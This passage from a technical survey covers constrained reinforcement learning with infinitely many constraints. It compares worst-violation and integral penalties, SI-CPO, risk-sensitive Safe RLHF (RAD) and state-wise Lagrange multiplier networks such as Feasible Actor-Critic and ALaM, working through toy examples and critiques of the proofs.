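Oustry and Cerulli prove that, for all of these rules, the error in the objective after $k$ rounds and the smallest worst violation so far are at most proportional to $1/k$. Reaching a tolerance of $\eta$ therefore takes at most on the order of $1/\eta$ rounds, compared with $1/\eta^2$ in EPO's bound. If their search is inexact but always finds an index with at least half of the worst violation, the bounds are four times as large. A designer should then halve the stopping threshold, because the true worst violation can be twice the one found.

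These rates require a strongly convex objective, constraints that are linear in the unknowns, and a solution that satisfies every constraint strictly. A CMDP with known transitions can meet these conditions if some policy has slack at every index and the designer adds a small strongly convex term to the objective. The rates don't apply to EPO, because its costs are not linear in the network's parameters and its search may return an index whose violation is only just above $\eta$ while a much larger violation exists elsewhere.

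## Replacing the family by one number: the maximum or the integral

An exchange method keeps a list of constraints and changes it during training. Other methods instead reduce the whole family of constraints to a single number that measures how badly a policy violates them, and train the policy to keep that number low. This number is usually either the largest violation over $Y$ or the integral of the positive violations.

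### The worst violation as a single constraint

Write the worst violation as

$$\varphi(\pi)=\max_{y\in Y}\,g_\pi(y).$$

The maximum exists because $Y$ is compact and $g_\pi$ is continuous. A policy satisfies every constraint exactly when its worst violation is zero or less, so the single constraint $\varphi(\pi)\le0$ can replace the infinite family.

Taking the maximum sometimes makes a problem much simpler. In the disc example, the maximum of $x_1\cos y+x_2\sin y-1$ over all angles is $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}-1$, so one circular boundary replaces infinitely many straight edges. In the problem from Seidel and Küfer, the expression $-y^2+2yx_1-x_2$ is largest at $y=x_1$, where it equals $x_1^2-x_2$. A short calculation then minimises $-x_1+\tfrac32x_2$ subject to $x_2\ge x_1^2$ and gives the exact solution $(1/3,\,1/9)$, which the exchange method only approached.

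Reinforcement learning rarely has a formula for $\varphi$, but training can use its gradient instead. If the worst index is unique, then by Danskin's theorem the gradient of $\varphi$ is the gradient of the violation at that index, with the index held fixed. The worst index moves when the policy changes, but the violation has zero derivative in $y$ at an interior peak, so this movement has no first-order effect.

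The drawback of using the maximum is that it has kinks where the worst index jumps. For example, suppose the ship passes north of the habitat with probability $p$ and south otherwise, and deposits one and a half times the limit somewhere on the side it passes. As a multiple of the limit, the violation is $1.5p-1$ in the north and $0.5-1.5p$ in the south. The larger of the two falls until $p=0.5$ and then rises, with a sharp corner at that point. *Exact penalty methods with adaptive discretization for nonsmooth semi-infinite optimization* (Bigi and Tomassini, 2026) gives the general rule that the generalised gradient at such a corner contains every weighted average of the gradients at the tied indices. At $p=0.5$, these averages are all the slopes from $-1.5$ to $1.5$. They include zero, as they should, because $p=0.5$ gives the lowest worst violation.

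An algorithm that follows the gradient at just one tied index will lower the northern peak, find that the southern one is now higher, and lower that instead. It keeps moving back and forth across the corner, and these movements shrink only if the step size does. Ties are common near the optimum because training lowers the highest peak until it is level with the next one.

Small errors in the search can also cause large errors in the gradient. In Seidel and Küfer's problem, an index that misses the worst one by $e$ gives a violation only $e^2$ too low, but a gradient off by $2e$. A search accurate to 0.0001 in the violation can therefore leave an error of 0.02 in the gradient. Near a tie between north and south, a tiny search error can reverse the gradient's sign. Yao and colleagues note that methods using approximate gradients of the maximum usually need strong assumptions to keep this error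 small.

One proposed method replaces the full search for the most violated constraint with a single uphill step in the index $y$ at each iteration, then updates a multiplier and the decision variables. For smooth convex problems, it needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ iterations. But it also requires the violation to be concave in $y$, which rules out a bay with several separate pollution peaks.

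### SI-CPO: improve the reward or repair the worst constraint

Semi-infinitely constrained policy optimisation (SI-CPO) is the second algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, alongside SI-CRL. It works with neural-network policies and needs neither multipliers nor a working set. Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected cumulative costs.
2. Search $Y$ for the index with the worst estimated violation.
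3. If that violation is at most $\eta$, record the policy as acceptable and take one training step that raises the reward.
4. Otherwise, take one training step that lowers the cost at that index.

After $T$ iterations, the algorithm picks one of the acceptable policies uniformly at random and returns it.

On the tent, the violation at the peak is $p-0.6$. Suppose training starts at $p=0$, each step changes $p$ by 0.03, and $\eta=0.01$. The policy climbs to 0.6 and then alternates between 0.63, which is unacceptable, and 0.6. Of the first 100 policies, 60 are acceptable, and their average reward is 0.495. A policy drawn at random from these 60 has a one in six chance of coming from early in the climb and earning less than half the optimum. After 1,000 iterations, the average is 0.588 and that chance has fallen to 2%.

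The switching rule comes from convex optimisation, where a short argument explains why it works. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and $G$ the largest size of any gradient. A step of size $\alpha$ reduces the squared distance to the optimum by at least $2\alpha$ times a gap, minus $\alpha^2G^2$. For a reward step, the gap is the shortfall in reward. For a cost step, it is more than $\eta$, because the current point exceeds the limit by more than $\eta$ while the optimum stays within it. The squared distance starts at $D^2$ and can't fall below zero, so with $\alpha=D/(G\sqrt T)$ the average gap over all $T$ steps is at most $DG/\sqrt T$. Once

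$$T\ge\Big(\frac{DG}{\eta}\Big)^2,$$

the average gap is at most $\eta$. The cost steps all have gaps above $\eta$, so there must be some reward steps, and their average shortfall must be at most $\eta$. For the tent, this takes 3,600 steps.

A neural-network policy isn't a convex problem. Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as the first attempt to extend this kind of switching to non-convex semi-infinite problems. They use the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities instead of the parameters. With a suitable number of iterations and enough data, they prove that with high probability

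$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}\big(J^*-J(\pi_t)\big)\le\epsilon+b,\qquad \max_{y\in Y}g_{\pi_t}(y)\le2\epsilon+b\ \text{ for every }t\in B,$$

where $B$ is the set of acceptable iterations, $\eta=\epsilon+b$ and $b$ is an error due to the policy class.

The number of iterations grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The 2023 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper also includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^6$. In the 2024 journal version, the theorems have $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ but the introduction still has the sixth power, a 10,000-fold difference at $\gamma=0.9$. The amount of data grows as $1/\big(\epsilon^4(1-\gamma)^{10}\big)$ when $b$'s underlying error is about as small as $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, that is $10^{14}$ environment steps before constants and logarithms, so the theorem is not useful for deciding how long a real run should be.

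The term $b$ makes a global guarantee possible without convexity, and it is demanding. It equals

$$b=\frac{\sqrt{R\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is a mean squared error that measures how well the available policy updates can match the advantages of the different actions, for the reward and for the cost at every index. $R$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the starting distribution. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=10$, keeping $b$ below 0.1 requires $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ to be at most $10^{-6}$. Zhang and colleagues note that the error can be close to zero for a rich enough policy class, but this is hard to check for a given network.

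The version that searches $Y$ at random also assumes that the worst index lies some distance from the boundary of $Y$. SI-CPO is a continuum method only because it searches over fresh indices. If the designer uses the same fixed grid in every search, SI-CPO reduces to a grid method, CRPO, which is an existing CMDP algorithm with the same switching rule.

### Which policy to deploy

SI-CPO's bound on violations covers every acceptable policy, so whichever one the algorithm draws is nearly safe at every index, but its bound on reward covers only the average of those policies. In the EPO paper, Zhang and colleagues object that SI-CPO draws its final policy from the training history and that its guarantees are only averaged and probabilistic. They are right about the reward, but the safety bound is probabilistic without being averaged. It can fail if, by chance, the cost estimates or the search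 of $Y$ are poor. EPO's theorem isn't probabilistic because it assumes that both steps succeed.

A designer can draw a new policy from the acceptable set at the start of every run instead of relying on a single random draw. The expected reward is then exactly the average in the theorem, and the expected cost at each index is an average over nearly safe policies, but the designer has to store many networks. Alternatively, the designer can keep only the acceptable policy with the highest reward, which is at least as high as the average. The designer then needs fresh runs to confirm the choice, because the policy with the highest estimated reward tends to be one that had lucky runs.

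Practitioners usually deploy the last policy of training, but that policy has no guarantee. On the tent, it may be $p=0.63$, just after a reward step has taken it over the limit. If no policy passes the test, the acceptable set is empty and the algorithm has nothing to return.

### Exact penalties and stationary points

A penalty is another way to use the worst violation. Training maximises

$$J(\pi)-\rho\max\big(0,\varphi(\pi)\big),$$

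where $\rho$ is the price of one unit of violation. On the tent, this is $p-\rho\max(0,\,p-0.6)$. If $\rho$ is below 1, breaking the limit pays and the best choice is $p=1$. If $\rho$ is above 1, the best choice is exactly 0.6. The penalty is called exact because a finite price is enough to remove the violation completely. A squared penalty is smoother but not exact: its solution is $p=0.6+1/(2\rho)$, which at $\rho=10$ still exceeds the limit by 0.05. So the kink that makes the maximum awkward to optimise also makes its penalty exact.

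Bigi and Tomassini combine this penalty with a growing set of indices. Their basic algorithm trains on the penalised problem with the current set. If the result satisfies the constraint at every index in $Y$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it adds the index with the worst violation to the set, and if the result also violates a constraint already in the set, it raises $\rho$ by a fixed factor.

Their theorems concern stationary points, which are roughly solutions that no small change can improve to first order without breaking a constraint. These are a more realistic target for neural-network training than the global optima that EPO's theorems assume. A local optimum is normally stationary, but a stationary point can be much worse than the global optimum. For example, a ship that has settled on a mediocre northern route may well be at a stationary point. The designer therefore can't use these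 theorems to compare the solution with $J^*$.

If $\rho$ stays bounded, every limit point of the algorithm's solutions is stationary for the problem with all of its infinitely many constraints. $\rho$ stays bounded if the decision variables lie in a compact set and, wherever the worst violation is zero or more, some permitted small change reduces it at a first-order rate. For convex constraints, it's enough that one point satisfies them all strictly.

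Without convexity, this condition can fail even when safe policies exist. Suppose the worst violation, as a function of the route, has two local minima, with values $-0.2$ and $0.1$. If training settles at the second, the policy stays unsafe, and raising $\rho$ only makes that minimum harder to leave. Bigi and Tomassini acknowledge that their algorithms can get stuck at such points.

The theory also requires exact costs, an exact search for the worst index and functions that are regular in a technical sense. Regularity permits kinks that point down, as in $|x|$, but not ones that point up, as in $-|x|$. Networks with the common ReLU activation can produce both kinds, so a smooth activation is the better choice for a designer who wants the theorems to apply. Even then, the theorems would not cover costs estimated from samples.

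Bigi and Tomassini's fastest variant penalises distance from the previous solution, replaces the objective with a linear approximation and drops constraints that have slack. They compared it with an older method that replaces the infinite family of constraints with an integral and penalises that integral. On three small problems, two of them with plainly non-convex objectives or constraints, the new method took 0.8 to 2.4 seconds and the integral method took 11 to 33. The objective values were nearly the same. The integral method always ended strictly within the limits, while the new method exceeded a limit on one problem by 0.00004.

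These problems have two variables and an index between 0 and 1, and the software solved non-convex subproblems with DIRECT, a global search method that becomes impractical with many variables, so the timings are weak evidence about training a network. On larger convex problems, the new method was also faster than three methods that add constraints as they go. For example, with 50 variables and an index in a 50-dimensional ball, it averaged 6 seconds, against 23 for the next fastest. On each of these larger problems, at least one slower method searched for the worst index less often than the new method did, so Bigi and Tomassini attribute the new method's speed mainly to easier subproblems.

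### The integral of positive violations

The integral adds up the violations over the whole index set and ignores slack:

$$I(\pi)=\int_Y\max\big(0,g_\pi(y)\big)\,dy.$$

Slack in one constraint therefore cannot offset a violation of another, unlike in a plain average. If $g_\pi$ is continuous, the integral is zero only when every constraint holds, because a violation at one point extends to a neighbourhood of that point.

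An integral is easier to estimate than a maximum. If the index set has volume 1 and the violations are exact, the average of $\max(0,g_\pi(y))$ over random indices is an unbiased estimate of the integral, and no search is necessary. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be higher than the true maximum. If 100 indices have a true violation of zero and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest estimate will be about 0.025 on average. In practice, the bias is smaller because the errors are usually correlated, since all the estimates come from the same runs.

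But training never gets the integral to exactly zero, and a small integral allows a narrow, high peak. In one dimension, suppose the violation changes by at most $L$ per unit of $y$. An interior peak of height $h$ must then be at least as wide as a triangle with base $2h/L$, whose area is $h^2/L$. If the integral is at most $\epsilon$, it follows that

$$h\le\sqrt{\epsilon L}.$$

At the edge of $Y$ only half the triangle has to fit, so the bound rises to $\sqrt{2\epsilon L}$.

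On the tent, a tolerance of 0.002 on the integral is looser than a tolerance of 0.01 on the worst violation. The best policy under the integral tolerance has $p\approx0.683$ and exceeds the limit by 0.083 at the peak. In higher dimensions, a peak takes up less of the volume, so the same integral allows a higher peak. With $L=11$ and an integral of at most 0.001, an interior peak can reach about 0.10 in one dimension, 0.45 in two and 2.1 in six. Guaranteeing a peak of at most 0.1 in six dimensions would require an integral below $10^{-12}$.

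A penalty on the integral is also not exact. On the tent with $p$ above 0.6, the integral is $(p-0.6)^2/(5p)$, which behaves like a squared penalty near the limit, so the incentive to remove a violation fades as the violation shrinks. With a penalty weight of $\rho=100$, the policy still exceeds the limit by 0.016, whereas the penalty on the maximum removes the violation at any weight above 1.

Some methods have proofs that require a policy satisfying the constraint with slack. No policy can satisfy $I(\pi)\le0$ with slack, however far it stays below the original limits, because the integral is never negative. To use these methods, the designer has to permit a small positive integral, which also allows a peak in the violation.

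### A harder case: lower cost at every quantile

In language-model training, for example, the choice of integral changes what the constraint means. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to write answers that score well under a reward model fitted to people's preferences. A variant, Safe RLHF, adds a second fitted model that scores how harmful an answer is, and limits the average harm score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that an average can hide rare but severe harm. They propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the whole distribution of harm scores with that of a reference model.

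Let $Q_\pi(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$, so that $Q_\pi(0.99)$ is the level that 1% of answers exceed. The aim is

$$Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every }q\in[0,1],$$

which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. This is a family of constraints with one index for each quantile. A quantile is not an expected cost, so the family does not fit the CMDP form directly. An equivalent version does come close: for every level $r$, the probability that an answer costs more than $r$ must be no higher than under the reference model.

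An integral of positive violations would add up $Q_\pi(q)-Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ wherever the new model is worse, and require the total to be small. RAD's constraint instead adds up the gaps wherever the new model is better, and requires the total to be large:

$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\,Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa=10$. Suppose a new model's cost is 11 lower than the reference model's at the first 99% of quantiles and 200 higher at the top 1%. The integral is $0.99\times11=10.89$, so the new model meets the constraint, although its most harmful answers are far worse than the reference model's. The size of the increase doesn't affect the integral, so the new model would still meet the constraint if the increase were above 1,089, which would make its average cost higher than the reference model's.

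RAD can also give the high quantiles more weight, but a model can still meet the constraint while raising the highest costs. One of RAD's weightings counts only the top 10% of quantiles, with a weight of 10, and corresponds to the average cost of the worst tenth of answers. Suppose a model lowers the cost by 12 between the 90th and 99th percentiles and raises it by 200 above the 99th. The weighted integral is $10\times0.09\times12=10.8$, which again meets the constraint. But the increase above the 99th percentile adds $10\times0.01\times200=20$ to the average cost of the worst tenth, so that average rises by $20-10.8=9.2$.

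Chittepu and colleagues note that the reduction in the weighted cost equals the integral of the improvements minus the integral of the deteriorations, so the constraint guarantees a reduction of $\kappa$ only if the second integral is zero. They say that this integral typically approaches zero as training converges. That is plausible when a change in the model lowers all the costs together, but the constraint provides no incentive to fix a quantile that has got worse. A designer could add one by also capping the integral of the deteriorations.

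In practice RAD uses finitely many quantile levels, estimated from a batch of sampled answers. Like a grid, this can miss part of the range, including the most harmful answers. In a batch of 64 answers, for example, there is a 53% chance that none comes from the most harmful 1%. To train the model, Chittepu and colleagues write the integral as the cost of transporting one distribution onto the other, and smooth that problem so that it has usable gradients.

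The RAD experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with a fine-tuned version as the reference. The cost model classified 55% of the reference model's answers as safe, and 93% of Safe RLHF's. The table gives the results for RAD's different weightings. Its last two columns come from HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, where GPT-4o-mini chose the less harmful of two answers. The remaining comparisons were ties.

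| Weight on the quantiles | Answers judged safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Near the 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Top 10% only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang (a weighting from insurance) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

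Five of the seven weightings gave a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF, though the cost model used in training also scored the results. HarmBench is the better test because neither its prompts nor its judge was used in training. On HarmBench, five weightings won more comparisons than they lost. But each had only three training runs, and results varied widely between runs, so only the power and exponential weightings have a clear lead. Their reward scores were about as high as Safe RLHF's, whereas the model trained on the top 10% alone was less helpful.

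These results do not establish lower cost at every quantile. Chittepu and colleagues report the integral of the improvements minus that of the deteriorations, which can be positive even if the tail is worse. Compared with Safe RLHF, the model trained on the top 10% had a lower cost in that tail but a higher cost on average.

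## A multiplier for every constraint: learning a function of prices

A penalty on the worst violation, or on its integral over $Y$, applies the same weight wherever the violation occurs. Lagrange multipliers allow a different weight at each index. Exchange methods use them to decide which constraints to drop, but a designer can also learn the multiplier as a function over all of $Y$, which removes the need for a list of constraints.

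### From a list of prices to a measure

For a finite list of constraints, the Lagrangian method maximises

$$J(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_\pi(y_i),\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the price of one unit of violation at $y_i$. Slack earns a refund at the same rate. On the tent, with only the peak on the list, this is $p-\lambda(p-0.6)$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best choice is $p=1$, and if it is above 1, the best choice is $p=0$. At $\lambda=1$, every $p$ scores 0.6. The correct price is therefore 1, but it leaves the agent indifferent between safe and unsafe policies.

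For a continuum of constraints, the sum becomes an integral, $\int_Y g_\pi(y)\,d\Lambda(y)$, where the measure $\Lambda$ assigns an amount of price to each region of $Y$. It can spread the price out or concentrate it at single points. The optimal measure on the tent is a point mass of size 1 at $y=0.125$. Every other constraint has slack at $p=0.6$, so its price is zero.

A smooth function cannot represent a point mass exactly, but it can approximate one with a narrow spike. If the price is spread evenly over all indices within $w$ of the peak, it enforces only the average constraint over that interval, where action A has an average cost of $1-2.5w$. With $w=0.04$, the policy can reach $p=0.667$ and exceed the limit by 0.067 at the peak. Reducing $w$ to 0.004 cuts the excess to 0.006, but the spike's height must rise from about 14 to about 126.

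Point masses can also arise in problems other than the tent. Where López and Still's small finite set of constraints gives the right optimal value, the optimal prices can be zero outside that set.

### An exact version for risk constraints

Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, work with the measure itself. In their main example, an investor compares a portfolio's return $z$ with a benchmark return $B$, such as that of a market index, which always lies between $a$ and $b$. For every level $\eta$ in $[a,b]$, the portfolio's average shortfall below $\eta$ must be no larger than the benchmark's:

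$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\eta-z)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\eta-B)\big].$$

Together these constraints ensure that every risk-averse investor would find the portfolio at least as good as the benchmark. Each one limits an expected cost, so the problem is still a linear program in the occupancy measure.

The prices on shortfall add up to a utility function, and the agent acts as if its reward were $r+u(z)$, with

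$$u(x)=-\int_a^b\max(0,\eta-x)\,d\Lambda(\eta).$$

Suppose the measure puts a weight of 2 on shortfall below a return of 0% and a weight of 1 on shortfall below 5%. A return of 3% then loses 2 units of utility, a return of $-1\%$ loses $2\times1+1\times6=8$, and any return above 5% loses nothing.

Haskell and Jain prove that, under continuity and boundedness conditions, the best reward equals the optimal value of the pricing problem. To show that some measure attains this value, they also assume that the prices stay bounded along a sequence approaching the value. If there are finitely many states, actions and benchmark values, ordinary linear programming duality is enough.

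A fixed grid is also exact when the benchmark takes finitely many values. Between two neighbouring benchmark values, the limit is a straight line in $\eta$ and the expected shortfall is convex, so the violation is convex and is largest at one of the two ends. Enforcing the constraint at the benchmark's values therefore leaves no violation between them.

Large problems still need approximation. Haskell and Jain suggest searching over weighted sums of a few chosen utility functions and sampling state-action pairs, as De Farias and Van Roy did. With $n$ utility functions, this method enforces $n$ weighted averages of the original constraints. If each utility function has a single kink, the method reduces to a fixed grid. Haskell and Jain set up the linear program for a portfolio example but do not solve it.

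### Sampling the hard indices

Another option is to replace the measure by a probability density and draw indices from it. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, do this for image classifiers that should withstand any small change $\delta$ to an image's pixels. For each image, the loss $\ell(\delta)$ must stay below a bound for every permitted change, and training makes these bounds as low as possible on average. The multiplier for an image is a distribution over changes,

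$$\lambda(\delta)=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \ell(\delta)-\mu\big)}{\gamma},$$

which ignores changes whose loss is below a cutoff $\mu$ and samples the rest in proportion to their excess. In this formula, $\gamma$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, the cutoff rises to the maximum loss and the distribution collapses onto the worst change.

Robey and colleagues argue that the best distribution has no point masses, so training does not need to find the worst change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this result. It is only approximately true on the tent. The peak cost is 1, but any density also samples lower costs, so its average is below 1. With a cutoff of 0.7, the average is 0.9, the same as for the spike with $w=0.04$. A density can match the worst case exactly only if the loss equals its maximum throughout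 a region.

Their algorithm, DALE, is not given the right cutoff. It takes uphill steps with random noise, which is meant to sample changes in proportion to the loss itself. On the tent, such sampling gives an average cost of about 0.70. A policy could then reach $p=0.86$ and exceed the limit by 0.26 at the peak.

DALE nevertheless did well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In one setting, a model trained with DALE correctly classified 85.0% of unaltered images and 50.1% of images altered by a 20-step gradient attack. Standard adversarial training with the same kind of attack reached 83.8% and 48.1%. The attack may miss the worst change to an image, so the accuracies on altered images are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

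### A network that prices every starting state

*Feasible Actor-Critic*, which requires safety from each feasible starting state, learns the prices with a neural network $\lambda_w(s)$ that takes the state as input. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[v(s)-\lambda_w(s)\big(v_c(s)-d\big)\Big]$$

over the policy, where $v(s)$ and $v_c(s)$ are the expected cumulative reward and cost from state $s$, and $d$ is the limit. The price network raises or lowers the price at each state as PPO-Lagrangian does for each listed constraint. The expectation weights each state by its frequency, so a state that is 100 times rarer needs a price 100 times higher to have the same effect.

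The prices also indicate whether the constraint can be met. In theory, the price is zero where the constraint has slack and finite where the policy just meets it. Where no policy is safe, the violation is always positive, so the price rises without limit. Ma and colleagues treat any price above a threshold as infinite. They set this threshold from the ratio of the reward gradient to the cost gradient, which gave 2 in their navigation tasks. In one episode, the price was above 2 when moving blocks stood in a robot's way. The robot turned and waited, and the price fell once the blocks moved away.

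These tasks allowed at most 10% of steps to be dangerous. The table compares Feasible Actor-Critic with three methods that limit only the average cost. The last column gives the number of test episodes, out of 100, in which more than 10% of steps were dangerous.

| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous steps | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
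| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

The drop in bad episodes is large, but Feasible Actor-Critic also had a much lower average cost and received less reward. A single-multiplier method with a stricter limit of 6% might also have had few bad episodes, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

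On three walking tasks with a speed limit, Feasible Actor-Critic earned more than all three baselines. The higher rewards more likely come from its underlying learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data while the baselines do not, than from the theorem Ma and colleagues offer as an explanation. It states that, under convexity assumptions, constraining each state separately earns at least as much as constraining the average. But if all starting states are feasible, a policy that is safe from each of them also meets the average limit, as they prove themselves, so the stricter problem cannot have a higher optimum. Their proof wrongly assumes that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other. For example, minimising $(x-y)^2+x^2$ over $y$ leaves $x^2$, which is convex.

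*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) later applied the same technique to real robots. It uses a multiplier for each state to limit how far a policy strays from a human operator's corrections, and allows more deviation where those corrections vary more.

### Why the prices oscillate

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training oscillates. The tent shows why, even with a single price. Suppose each update adds $0.1(1-\lambda)$ to $p$ and $0.1(p-0.6)$ to $\lambda$. While $p$ is above 0.6, the price rises. Once the price passes 1, $p$ starts to fall, but the price keeps rising until $p$ is back at 0.6. $p$ then falls well below 0.6 before the price drops back to 1 and $p$ starts to rise again. Each cycle takes about 63 updates and is about 37% wider than the last, until $p$ reaches 0 or 1 or the price reaches zero.

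A network adds problems of its own, because all states share its parameters. A violation at $s$ changes the price at another state $s'$ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(v_c(s)-d\big)\,\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(s'),$$

whether or not the policy is safe from $s'$. A hazard can therefore raise the price in safe areas nearby. The price at the hazard can also disappear: when the policy stops going there, new data come from elsewhere, and training on those data can overwrite the high price while the hazard is still there.

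Feasible Actor-Critic reduces the oscillation by updating the multipliers a third as often as the policy, and by starting to train the multiplier network only when the expected cost is close to the limit.

### ALaM: an immediate penalty and a fixed target

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, change both updates. Let $F_\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of unsafe steps that policy $\pi$ takes from state $s$, which should be zero. Their method, ALaM, trains the policy to maximise

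$$J(\pi)-\frac{1}{2\rho}\int\Big(\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F_\pi(s)\big)^2-\lambda(s)^2\Big)ds.$$

The gradient of this expression uses $\max(0,\lambda+\rho F_\pi)$ as the price. This price rises as soon as the violation rises, before the price network has changed. On the tent with $\rho=1$ and the same step size, this makes each cycle about 4% the size of the previous one. It also removes the indifference at $\lambda=1$, because $p=0.6$ is now the only best choice.

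The second change concerns the price network. Instead of pushing the prices up or down in proportion to the violation, ALaM gives the network a target,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho F_\pi(s)\big),$$

and trains it to match by minimising the squared error. The first step of this regression is still ordinary gradient ascent. Where the target is positive, the gradient of the squared error is $-2\rho F_\pi\nabla_w\lambda_w$, so the step has the same direction as before and only its size differs. If the target stays fixed, later steps can correct the side effects, because a safe state whose price has been dragged up is now above its own target. ALaM takes five such steps after every 200 policy updates.

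The factor $\rho$ grows by 1% whenever a root-mean-square measure of the violation exceeds $1/\rho$, up to a cap of 5, which keeps the gradients from exploding.

Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with five runs per task and 4 million steps per run. The agents, which ranged from a simple point robot to a four-legged "ant", had to reach goals, press buttons, circle a track or run within a speed limit. The seven baselines included Feasible Actor-Critic's price network, a single-price method, two methods that damp the price in other ways, and CRPO, the algorithm that SI-CPO reduces to on a fixed grid.

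Averaged over all tasks after rescaling, ALaM had the highest return and the lowest cost. The price network from Feasible Actor-Critic oscillated strongly, and the two damped methods were steadier but often had lower returns. All four baselines used SAC, as ALaM did, which makes the comparisons informative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the regression with gradient ascent and kept the quadratic penalty, the oscillations grew and performance fell, so the regression seems to help too. None of the baselines enforced the constraint on a grid of states, so the experiments test ways of stabilising prices but do not compare a continuum with a grid.

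Zhang and colleagues also plotted the learned prices at different robot speeds. As speed increased, the price rose around obstacles, because the robot needs more room to brake, and fell inside them, because it leaves sooner. Feasible Actor-Critic's network gave almost the whole area a high price at high speed. The plots make physical sense, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well the prices predict violations.

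### Where the convergence proof falls short

A proof shows that ALaM's prices converge to an optimal price function, and that any limit of its policies is safe from every starting state and earns the highest possible reward. The proof assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, that the network can represent any price function, that the reward is concave in the policy, and that $F_\pi(s)$ is convex in it.

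Driving past an obstacle violates the convexity assumption. Steering left or right is safe, but the average of the two hits the obstacle. Choosing between left and right at random would also be safe, but the theorem covers only deterministic policies.

In the ship task, every constraint averages over the same voyages, so all the constraints are linear in one occupancy measure. This does not hold when the index is the starting state, because each constraint then has its own occupancy measure, and all of these measures depend nonlinearly on one shared policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore present convexity as a necessary assumption.

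Besides convexity, the proof needs an optimal price function whose square has a finite integral. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that a neural network's output is bounded on a compact set. Each network in the sequence is bounded, but the optimum may still be a point mass. On the tent, as spikes narrow, they approach the optimal value and the integral of their square grows without limit. ALaM's exact updates would still bring $p$ to 0.6 there, but the prices would never converge to a function.

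In practice, ALaM also replaces the integrals over all states with averages over recorded ones, which gives little weight to rare states. Suppose a dangerous kind of state makes up 1 in 10,000 of the recorded states. A batch of 256 has a 97% chance of containing none of them, so the network has to extrapolate their multipliers from other states. A search for the worst state could find such a state even if the policy rarely visits it, provided the cost estimates there are accurate enough.

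### No finite price for a limit of zero

The number of unsafe steps cannot be negative, so with a limit of zero no policy has any slack, and a finite optimal price may not exist. Suppose driving at speed $p$ earns $p$ and causes harm $F=p^2$, with no harm allowed. The only safe choice is $p=0$, but maximising $p-\lambda p^2$ at price $\lambda$ gives $p=1/(2\lambda)$, which is positive for every finite price. This example meets the convexity assumptions of ALaM's theorem. With $\rho=5$, its exact updates would reach a price of about 15 and a speed of about 0.03 after 1,000 rounds, and each further tenfold reduction in speed would take about 1,000 times as many rounds.

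With a zero limit, the price also can never fall, because $F_\pi$ is never negative and so the target $\max(0,\lambda+\rho F_\pi)$ is never below the current price. An overestimate of the cost therefore raises the price permanently, unless later updates to the network erase the increase. ALaM makes overestimates more likely by using the larger of two cost estimates.

In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit to 0.1, which they say prevents overly cautious policies. With this slack, the optimal price in the driving example becomes finite, at about 1.6. When the estimated cost is zero, the price can fall by up to 0.5 per update at $\rho=5$. But the slack permits some harm, because with their discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to take an unsafe step 230 steps after the start is within the limit at the starting state.

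The tolerance does not help in states where no policy can meet even the relaxed limit, because the price there still rises forever. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) caps the price at a value above every finite optimal price. Nobody knows that value before training, and if the cap is too low, the policy may break constraints it could have met.

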